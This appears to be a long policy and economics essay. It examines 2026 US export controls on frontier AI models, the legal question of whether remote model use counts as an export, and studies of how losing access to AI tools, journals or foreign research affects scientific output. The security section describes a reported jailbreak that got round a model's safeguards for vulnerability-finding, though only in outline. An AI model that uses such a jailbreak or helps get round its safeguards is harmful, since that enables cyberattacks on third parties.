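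On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. A licence was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers began regaining access to Fable the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and Lutnick wrote publicly that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. But according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy Commerce, particularly about foreign users. Other developers therefore could not have learned from the episode how to avoid the same treatment.

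### What a deemed export means for a doctoral student

Under US law, an export can take place entirely within the United States, even within a single room.

Suppose Ayesha, a Pakistani citizen, is studying for a doctorate in computer science in the United States on a student visa. Her supervisor has source code that requires a licence for export to Pakistan. He needs that licence to e-mail the code to a colleague in Karachi. He also needs it to give the code to Ayesha in his office, because releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country.

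The export counts as going to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If Ayesha had moved to Canada and gained permanent residence before coming to Ohio, the export would be to Canada, and her supervisor might not need a licence. If she gets a green card, she is no longer a foreign person and the rule stops applying to her. Published information is also exempt, including lectures, textbooks and journal articles. Universities have had to follow these rules for decades, mainly in fields such as aerospace and semiconductors.

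The June letter differed in two ways. Licence requirements usually vary by country, but this one applied equally to all countries, so a Norwegian student would have been no better off than Ayesha. And Ayesha would have lost access to a general-purpose tool, which she might have wanted for debugging code or checking a proof.

If Anthropic had been able to carry out the letter as written, Ayesha's American lab partner could have kept using Fable. It is less clear whether the partner could have typed in Ayesha's question and shown her the answer. Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention individual answers, but Greenberg Traurig advised that indirect use by foreign employees could also count as a deemed export. If the lab's shared coding tool used Fable, someone would have had to block Ayesha from the tool or connect it to a different model. A university with thousands of foreign students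 might well have switched Fable off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

The exemption of 26 June might not have helped her even if the annex had included her university, because it covered employees and a student living on a scholarship may not be one. Tomás, the Brazilian visiting researcher whose university in Recife still pays him, would have had the same problem.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

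OpenAI received no such letter, but it also limited access to its models at the government's request. On 26 June it announced the GPT-5.6 family, whose strongest model is Sol, and gave the models only to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It expected that agreeing would get the models to everyone else sooner.

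About 20 customers had approval at that point, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), and OpenAI did not name them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or process behind the decisions.

On 9 July OpenAI began releasing Sol to the public after the administration approved it, as Quartz (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the company planned an open launch for 26 June, so the government's request delayed most users by 13 days. OpenAI had found Sol better than GPT-5.5 at long analyses in genomics, and genomics labs outside the group had to use the older model in the meantime. The delay was short compared with the roughly four months by which open models trail closed ones, and it applied equally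 to American and foreign labs.

The table shows what each rule meant for four academics, none of whom works for a developer.

| Rule | American in Ohio | Foreign doctoral student in Ohio | Norwegian in Oslo | Chinese citizen in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' country lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Letter of 12 June, as written | Yes | Only with a licence | Only with a licence | Only with a licence, and still barred by Anthropic's list |
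| Letter of 12 June, as Anthropic applied it | No | No | No | No |
| Mythos 5 from 26 to 30 June | Only at a listed organisation | Only if employed by a listed organisation | Only if employed by a listed organisation | No |
| GPT-5.6 from 26 June to 9 July | Only at an approved customer | Only at an approved customer | Only at an approved customer | No |

OpenAI did not publish nationality rules for the GPT-5.6 preview, so its row assumes that approval went by organisation.

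### Who chooses the trusted partners

Before June, developers chose the first users of their restricted models. Anthropic did so for Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could have new models from both developers. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, recounts the report and adds that both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

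Two anonymous sources are weak evidence by themselves, but Lutnick had already claimed the right to alter the Mythos list whenever he liked, and OpenAI had already described giving officials the names of its partners. The White House could also be correct in a narrow sense, since nothing in the executive order requires a developer to take part. But a developer that refuses knows that Commerce can send it an is-informed letter on a Friday evening, and HSF Kramer advises clients that this threat makes staying out risky.

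Officials finished the framework in early August and the companies agreed to it, but the White House decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that the public therefore does not know which models it covers, where the thresholds lie or which organisations are trusted partners. One provision that did become public is that the framework expressly does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The article also reports that officials were negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models. For a foreign laboratory, downloaded weights remain the only kind of access that this system does not restrict.

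The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review, the June letter and the approval of GPT-5.6 amount to a licensing system, even though Trump had ruled one out in the order. The Center is a left-leaning policy institute and a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which would let a president favour one company or political party without anyone finding out.

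The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, writes that outsiders could not tell, among other things, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign university that wants early access cannot find out whether it is eligible, or even whether eligibility depends on nationality, the kind of work it does or an official's opinion of it.

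### Is using a model remotely an export?

Commerce based the June letter on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations allows it to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that fear. But the firm knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

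A harder problem for Commerce is that a licence requirement applies only if there is an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of it.

Model weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a rule about weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might be needed to fix the fault.

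Dangerous answers could qualify too. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the item is software for cyberattacks, an answer containing a working attack might count as technology. But this theory depends on the content of each answer, so a proof in number theory or a summary of articles about frogs would not be controlled. It gives no reason to stop a foreign scientist from using the model for most research, unless the developer's filters are too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

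Anthropic took the letter to mean the third possibility, that any remote use is an export. The government's past statements weigh against this reading. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found these opinions still posted on BIS's website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule, in which BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release of it. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

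In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The House also seems to have assumed that BIS lacks this power, since the bill would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

Commerce's best reply is that if a rival can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the answers, which is called distillation, then access resembles a transfer of the technology. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny because it has often accused Chinese developers of distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-runnable form that a computer program produces from programmers' source code. An expert can sometimes recover source code from object code with great effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.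 If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

Distillation also requires many queries. A company that sends millions of carefully chosen questions may be able to train a similar model on the answers, but Ayesha can't do that with the few hundred she sends about her thesis. The risk of distillation could justify limits on volume or closer checks on large customers, but it is a weak reason to exclude every foreign individual.

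Anthropic may have had another defence, because the regulations exempt software already widely available to the public. It is unclear whether this exemption covers a model that people can use but not download.

Other laws would not obviously have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute behind such sanctions protects "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers. Commerce could also write a public rule with its own control code and technical thresholds, as it did in 2025. Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that BIS keeps for newly controlled items, which would at least let every developer know which models are controlled.

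Anthropic never took the matter to court, but its customer Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Five days earlier, members of Congress had raised doubts in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), which called the action "a significant new application" of export powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. This ended the immediate harm but did not settle whether the department could impose such controls again.

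The lawyers are not unanimous. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear, while *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls equating access with release "a considerable stretch". Both agree that there is a stronger legal basis for controlling weights than for controlling use. If courts take that view and Congress does not change the law, the government would have trouble excluding foreign scientists from a model on sale to Americans. It could still ask a developer not to sell the model to anyone, as it did with GPT-5.6.

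### The security case and the objections to it

The government justified the controls on security grounds unrelated to science. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, gave its account publicly. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and that the controls were a last resort after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's conduct for a loss of trust.

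Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic does not believe that any developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and warned that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases.

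Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings and sided with Anthropic. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order. His view carries some weight because he had seen more than most outsiders, but the government may have had classified evidence that he could not have judged.

Politics makes the case harder to assess. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over how the military could use its models, and the department's head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls. In June, the government reportedly had no plans to apply the controls to models with similar abilities. But two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that they were worried about cyber capabilities in general and not only about Anthropic.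 OpenAI had found that Sol could identify weaknesses in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

The two sides were closer on principle than the quarrel suggests. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models if outside experts assessed them and there were protections against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated this position while complying with the order, but objected to a secret letter with no stated standard.

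Even if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, it does not explain why only foreigners should have been excluded. An American criminal could have used the same technique and would have kept his access under the letter as written. If Fable's safeguards had failed, the natural remedy was to repair them or withdraw the model from everyone. If the fear was foreign intelligence services, the controls were too broad, because they covered people such as Norwegian mathematicians, and too easy to evade, because they relied on Anthropic to detect a spy using an American's account.

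## What happened when people lost access to AI models

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, every user lost the model on the same evening, regardless of their skill and for reasons unrelated to their work. This made the suspension a natural experiment. Ordinary comparisons between users and non-users of a new model are hard to trust, because early adopters are often more skilled to begin with and may save the model for their hardest tasks.

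Italy's data protection authority had created a similar opportunity for researchers in 2023, when its action led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks. The studies of both events cover programmers, who publish much of their work daily. There is less evidence about scientists, and it comes from other sources.

### The suspension of Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 Fable users before, during and after their 19 days without the model. The data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Programmers propose changes to a project by opening a pull request, which someone with permission can then merge into the project. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can sign a pull request with the name of the model that helped write it, so Hua could see who had used Fable.

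All 297 developers had opened at least one pull request naming Fable in the three days between its release and the government's order. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who worked with Opus 4.8, the best Claude model still available during the suspension, and never named Fable. The main measure was the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Fable users' signed pull requests that named Fable | All Fable users' pull requests merged within seven days |
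|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 26 May to 9 June | None | 92.7% |
| Available | 9 to 12 June | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Suspended | 15 to 30 June | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| Restored | 2 to 15 July | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The last column alone cannot show Fable's effect, because merge rates also change with holidays, deadlines and who is working. So Hua compared the change among Fable users with the change among Opus users on the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. If both groups merge less in one week, Fable cannot be the reason. Hua also compared each developer only with themselves, so a group of unusually careful programmers would not distort the result.

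The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available than during the suspension. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so Fable may have helped a little, had no effect or done slight harm. Developers did not use Fable for every pull request. For pull requests that did use it, Hua estimated a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

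Hua also compared two phases in which nobody had Fable, the suspension and the weeks before its release. The groups should have changed by the same amount, but the estimated difference was −2.6 points. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

Fable users did not slow down during the suspension either. On average they opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. There was no reliable comparison group for these counts, so Hua used ordinary model upgrades to test the effect on the amount of work.

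Among 1,208 developers who switched to a newer model across five upgrades between April and September 2026, the merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). Because developers chose whether to switch, these results are weaker evidence of cause than the suspension, but the samples are larger.

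The speed formula gave the better-equipped country a lead of 5%, 15% or 43%, depending on how much of the work AI could speed up. Hua's interval for the weekly figure includes 5% but excludes 15% and 43%. Either AI was speeding up a small part of these programmers' work, or successive models differed by less than assumed in the formula's example.

### What the result says about stronger models

Fable scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Hua concludes that such gains did not help people finish more work, and warns regulators and buyers that differences in benchmark scores will probably not lead to differences in users' productivity.

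Hua's main explanation is that programmers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model can already do. Hua cites a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers in which more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. People who never give a better model harder problems gain little from it. For example, a chemist who uses Fable only to write plotting scripts would lose almost nothing by going back to Opus.

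This is plausible, but merged pull requests are a poor way to detect better work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmers who wrote them did 95% of the merging, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows mainly that the programmer was satisfied. More than 90% of pull requests were already being merged, which left little room for improvement. Hua looked at merges within an hour, which had more room to improve, and found no change, but the interval ran from −5.8 to +5.8 points. Each merged pull request also counts once, whether it corrects a typo or adds a month's worth of features.

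The sample was also narrow. During the suspension, only 84 of the 253 active Fable users opened a pull request that named Claude, and those pull requests made up about 7% of the group's work. Hua could not see which tools they used for the rest. When Hua counted all their pull requests and gave each developer equal weight, so that the busiest did not dominate, Fable's advantage rose to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.1. That was the only statistically significant gain among the many versions of the suspension analysis, and one such result is not surprising among so many.

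The effect of restoring access to Fable is hard to isolate. Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on the model. An American holiday also fell in the same fortnight, and Anthropic had just released another model, Sonnet 5.

Developers also had a very good substitute in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only 12 days before Fable. On 24 July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which scored 79.2% on the same benchmark. Even if Fable had never come back, its users could have had a model with nearly the same score about six weeks after they first tried Fable.

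Newer models did help in an experiment by Merali that Hua cites. Each year of progress in models cut the time needed for consulting, data analysis and management tasks by about 8%. At that rate, people using models four months behind the newest, roughly the lag of open models, would need about 3% longer. An effect that small could easily fail to show up in Hua's data.

The suspension study is therefore fairly good evidence that losing the newest model for a few weeks does little harm to everyday programming. It is much weaker evidence about difficult problems, because Hua found no sign that developers gave newer models harder tasks.

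### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The Italian authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned on 28 April. Programmers in Italy lost access while programmers in neighbouring countries kept it, so this ban resembles unequal access between countries more closely than the Fable suspension does. But the chatbot was much weaker than today's models, and many programmers evaded the ban.

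*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They attributed the drop to Italian developers spending those days getting round the ban instead of working.

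A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 users and four working days on each side of the ban, and added Spain to the comparison. They found no systematic loss of output among experienced developers. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to do any productive work on a given day during the first two business days of the ban, and the effect then shrank.

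The two papers' headline numbers conflict less than they appear to, because the papers measured different kinds of output. The 50% fall was in software releases, meaning finished versions that other people can install, and it appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. These users had about a 2.4% chance of making a release on any given day, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. At the 2.4% average, only about 440 of the roughly 18,300 user-days in the sample included a release, across all three countries. Given the standard error, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

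The first paper also found no significant change in broader measures of activity. The second used such measures for its main results, so the dramatic figure no longer appeared. It did find that Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request), but closing an issue was also rare, with a chance of about 1.4% a day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found the gain among novices when they separated accounts created since 2017 from older ones. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they could not recognise. In one test they cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. If bad answers were the reason, the finding probably does not apply to current models, which write far better code.

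A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), covered a longer period. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and matched Italians with similar users abroad. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among novices, defined here as the newest quarter of accounts, while more experienced groups showed no significant change.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
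|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the ban began | Two working days, then three more | Four working days | Four weeks, then four with access restored |
| Main measure | Chance of releasing software that day | Chance of any productive activity that day | Number of new projects, code changes and pull requests each week |
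| Overall result | About 50% lower for two days, among users with an affiliation | No significant change | 6.4% lower |
| Novices | Not the main comparison | About 10% more likely to be active for two days | 15.2% lower |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper to its short window, since software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. That cannot be the whole reason, because Bonabi and colleagues' own estimate for the first week was already about 8% below the week before the ban. The studies also use different measures, so a novice's drop from ten code changes a day to five would count as a loss in their study, while the 2024 paper would still count that novice as active. This difference could explain why Kreitmeir and Raschky missed a loss, but not why they found a gain, so the evidence on novices remains contradictory.

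The 6.4% figure may also be a little high. In the weekly estimates, Italian output seems to have been drifting down relative to the other countries in the two months before the ban, although none of those differences was statistically significant. The fall is about 4% when measured against only the last four weeks before the ban.

Even at 6.4%, the loss is what the speed formula would predict if ChatGPT tripled the speed of about a tenth of the work. The 6.4% figure is an average over everyone in the sample, many of whom had probably never used ChatGPT, so the loss among regular users would have been larger.

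The harm also showed little sign of growing over time. Compared with the week before the ban, output was about 8% lower in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Bonabi and colleagues say novices did not fully recover in the month after ChatGPT returned, but the novices' output in that month was not significantly different from before the ban. Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. That result was only weakly significant, but it suggests that they learned less as well as producing less.

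Quispe and Grijalba (2024) studied longer restrictions in *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development*, comparing countries with and without legal access to ChatGPT. They found more code uploads, projects and active developers per 100,000 people where ChatGPT was available. But restricted countries such as China and Russia differ from the rest in many other ways, and people there used ChatGPT despite the restrictions.

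### Scientists in countries without legal access

By August 2023, about 22% of preprints from China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, showed signs of ChatGPT in their abstracts, compared with about 11% of those from countries where the service was available. Preprints are papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) made this estimate in *Where there's a will there's a way*. More than 80% of the preprints they studied from countries without access were Chinese.

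To detect ChatGPT's edits, the researchers had it polish abstracts written before its release, then trained four standard text classifiers to tell the originals from the polished versions. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common after polishing, but the classifiers used the full text, not just these words. Each classifier estimated the probability that ChatGPT had edited an abstract, and the program labelled the abstract as ChatGPT's work if the four estimates averaged more than 50%.

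The classifier wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. These errors were about as common or more common in countries with legal access, so they do not explain the gap. Demand for help with English explains it better, but when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was still about two points higher in those without access.

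In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, use did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. The gap grew after that, but before China's first major domestic chatbot opened to the public at the end of August 2023. OpenAI's restrictions evidently did not keep Chinese scientists from using ChatGPT to write.

But the study measured only one kind of use. A Korean physicist who relied on ChatGPT for data analysis but wrote her own abstract would count as a non-user, while a Chinese physicist who used it once to correct his English would count as a user. Scientists in one country might also use a tool more than those in another and still benefit less from it. The study did not measure how much money, time or reliability scientists lost by evading the restrictions.

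Bao and colleagues measured only small benefits from ChatGPT. They compared preprints by the same senior author and found that those with signs of ChatGPT use ranked about two percentiles higher in views and downloads on the biology and medicine servers. They found no significant difference in citations or in the standing of the journals that published the preprints. They favor the interpretation that ChatGPT helps scientists produce more papers without improving their quality.

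*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) found a similar pattern among social and behavioural scientists. It linked AI-assisted writing to about 0.46 extra papers per researcher in 2025, but to only about a 1% improvement in journal placement. Researchers chose whether to use AI, so some of the extra papers may reflect differences between those who adopted it and those who didn't. Both studies are also about writing, and a country could fall behind in discovery even if its researchers' writing didn't suffer.

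### Scientists who were given AI help

No study has yet measured what scientists produce before and after losing a frontier model. The closest large experiment tested giving scientists AI feedback instead. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 31,020 preprints posted in early 2024 into two groups. They e-mailed AI-written comments to one group's authors and nothing to the other's, then counted revisions over the following month.

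Authors who received comments posted 12.55% more revisions, a rise from roughly 4.0 to 4.5 per hundred papers, so very few authors acted differently because of the comments. The increase was about 20% for papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language, and close to zero for other papers. It was about 19% among early-career authors, with no significant effect among senior ones.

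If scientists with the least access to expert colleagues gain most from AI comments, they may also lose most when they can't get them. Restrictions would then be especially harmful to young researchers and to countries outside the English-speaking world. But the experiment does not establish this. The group without AI comments received no e-mail, so some authors in the other group may have revised their papers only because a message reminded them to. Wang and colleagues think the reminder is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because the authors who got comments also used AI slightly more in later papers. Revising a paper also doesn't necessarily improve it, and authors in both groups could have asked a chatbot for comments themselves.

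### From weeks without a model to years behind

Long bans can do more harm than the effects of short ones suggest. A programmer who loses access to a model for 19 days can postpone a difficult job until access returns, and still has the code the model has already written. A four-week ban is unlikely to make people change career, redesign a doctoral programme or move abroad. Most scientific papers take far longer than four weeks to produce, so even a severe disruption would barely change publication counts.

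But estimates from short bans can also overstate the harm of losing access, because they include the disruption of changing tools, which people go through only once. If Italian developers really did lose two days to getting round the ban, it would be wrong to extrapolate that loss to a whole year.

A country that always gets models late is in a different situation from a country under either ban, because its researchers have good AI but others have better. Of these studies, Hua's analysis of upgrades comes closest to measuring this, since it compares work done with successive models. The results suggest that being one model behind makes little difference in routine coding, and this probably holds for the many scientists who use AI mainly to write analysis scripts. But Hua only compared each model with the next. Between April and September, the Opus models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from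 53.4% to 89.9%, and nobody has measured how much less a programmer would get done by keeping the oldest of them while everyone else upgraded.

The results also do not carry over easily to fields such as mathematics. If only the withheld model can prove a theorem, researchers without access lose the credit for the proof to someone who has it, and counting merged pull requests would not measure that loss.

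The June suspension could not test this kind of rivalry between countries, because Americans and foreigners lost Fable together. Even if only foreigners had lost it, 19 days would have been too short to see much effect on science.

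## What happened when scientists lost or gained other research inputs

Frontier models are too new for anyone to have followed scientists for a decade after they lost access to one, but economists have done similar studies of older research inputs. They have studied scientists whom the First World War cut off from foreign journals, universities in poorer countries that gained cheap access to journals, and biologists who gained easier access to genetically engineered mice. How much these cases tell us about AI depends on how similar journals and mice are to models as research inputs.

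### Scientists cut off by the First World War

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries, such as Britain and France, lost contact with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. This cut each side off from important research. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and British and French scientists about 35%. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that shut scientists from the Central Powers out of international associations and many conferences until 1926.

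Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how isolated the two sides became. They read the dates that Harvard's librarians had stamped on journals when they arrived, and counted the references in 35,126 papers. The last column of the table shows how much the share of references to recent research from the enemy side fell, relative to the share to recent research from the author's own country.

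| Period | Delay before a German chemistry journal reached Harvard | Conferences closed to Germans | Fall in references to recent enemy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 26 days | None | – |
| War | About 500 days in 1917 | Few conferences took place | 22 points |
| Boycott | About 150 days in 1919, 100 in 1921–23 | All in 1919, about half by 1925 | 25 points |
| After the boycott | Almost as short as before the war | Fewer than 15% | 19 points |

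Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar research as before, so they probably left out the newer work because they didn't know about it, not because they refused to cite the enemy.

To find out whether this harmed research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had lost a lot with scientists who had lost little. For each field in each country, they worked out where the frontier research cited before the war came from. American biochemists took 32% of it from the enemy side, mainly Germany, and American biologists only 6%. Both groups lived in the same country and went through the same war, so if losing German research mattered, the biochemists' output should have fallen relative to the biologists' after 1914.

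Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to study what happened when World War I cut off access to enemy research. They estimated that output in a field like American biochemistry fell by about a third relative to one like American biology. Italian physicists had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that had used only its own country's frontier work.

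Scientists also produced fewer of the best papers. Before the war, a scientist in one of the dependent fields had about a one in a thousand chance each year of publishing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. Isolation reduced that chance to roughly zero, though the estimate is based on only 234 nominees because such papers are so rare.

Iaria and colleagues measured novelty by counting words that had never appeared in a paper's title before, such as "isotope". They then searched 2.5 million American patents for the same words. "Magnetron", which a physicist introduced in 1923, appeared more than 9,500 times, because the device became important for radar and microwave ovens. Scientists who had depended on enemy research introduced fewer new words after 1914, and fewer that later appeared in patents. For a field like American biochemistry, these effects were 0.07 and 0.05 standard deviations,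 smaller than the effect of 0.1 on the number of papers.

Iaria and colleagues tested for other reasons the war might have hurt the most dependent fields more. The result held when they left out chemists, many of whom were working on weapons, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also checked over 6,500 obituaries and found that the dependent scientists had not died in greater numbers.

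Scientists who relied on research from friendly foreign countries, whose journals arrived with much shorter delays, had an estimated loss about half as large as those who relied on enemy research. In the main analysis, however, this difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that losing foreign research did harm than that the amount of harm depended on whether the research came from enemies or allies.

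The losses persisted after access returned. In 1930, four years after the boycott ended, the most dependent scientists had still not recovered relative to the others. The study followed only people who already had university posts by 1914, so it does not show whether a younger generation caught up. The two sides were also still citing each other less than before the war, even though the journals were arriving almost on time.

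### Cheap journals for poorer countries

Many university libraries in poorer countries could not afford scientific journals. Research4Life, a partnership between United Nations agencies and publishers, gives them online access, which is free in the poorest countries and requires a small annual fee in somewhat richer ones. Its health programme, Hinari, began in 2002 and serves at least 270,000 researchers, according to WIPO (2024), the UN's intellectual property agency. A programme for environmental science, OARE, followed in 2006.

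Universities that sign up may be better run or already improving, so comparing them with the rest could exaggerate the benefit. The main studies of both programmes therefore also compare fields. Suppose a university in Nairobi joins OARE. Its ecologists gain thousands of relevant journals, but its economists gain very few. If both groups increase their publications by similar amounts, the university is probably improving for other reasons. If the ecologists' publications increase more than the economists', and this doesn't happen at universities that never joined, the journals are the most likely explanation.

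Mueller-Langer, Scheufen and Waelbroeck (2020), in *Does Online Access Promote Research in Developing Countries?*, applied this method to 2,490 institutions in Kenya, Nigeria, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. OARE raised output by 29.6% (confidence interval 18.5% to 40.6%). An average institution published seven articles in twelve and a half years, so this meant about two more. Researchers also cited 14.5% more articles from OARE's journals, which is consistent with their reading them.

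Hinari had a larger estimated effect, raising institutions' publications by about 41% and their clinical trials by about 21% (Cuntz, Mueller-Langer and colleagues, 2025, *Access to Science and Innovation in the Developing World*).

Both estimates came down between draft and publication. Mueller-Langer, Scheufen and Waelbroeck (2018) reported a gain of 48% to 57% in an earlier version of the OARE study. Research4Life's *WIPO Study* advertised a rise of "up to 75%" based on the Hinari draft. The higher draft figures still circulate, and they are a reason to treat the published estimates as approximate. Davis (2011) found no effect of free access on output in sub-Saharan Africa.

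The comparison between fields may also credit Hinari with growth that had another cause. A university that opens a medical school may join Hinari because of it, and its health researchers would then publish more with or without the journals. Another reason for doubt is that Hinari raised the share of references going to its own journals by only about one percentage point, from an average of 9%. Researchers can learn from articles they never cite, but this increase is small compared with the 41% rise in publications.

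The strongest institutions tended to gain most. Under OARE, the least productive ones barely benefited. The Hinari draft, by Cuntz, Mueller-Langer and colleagues (2024), estimated that the least productive institutions gained 0.40 papers a quarter, those in the middle 0.68 and the most productive 0.62. These are absolute gains, and 0.40 papers could be a large proportional gain for an institution that publishes very little. Institutions in countries that had to pay for access gained more than those with free access, 0.85 papers against 0.60, probably because they had more money for other research needs. The draft found no sign that the extra research was contributing to patents.

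More than five years after OARE began, only about 5% of the eligible institutions in the five countries had joined.

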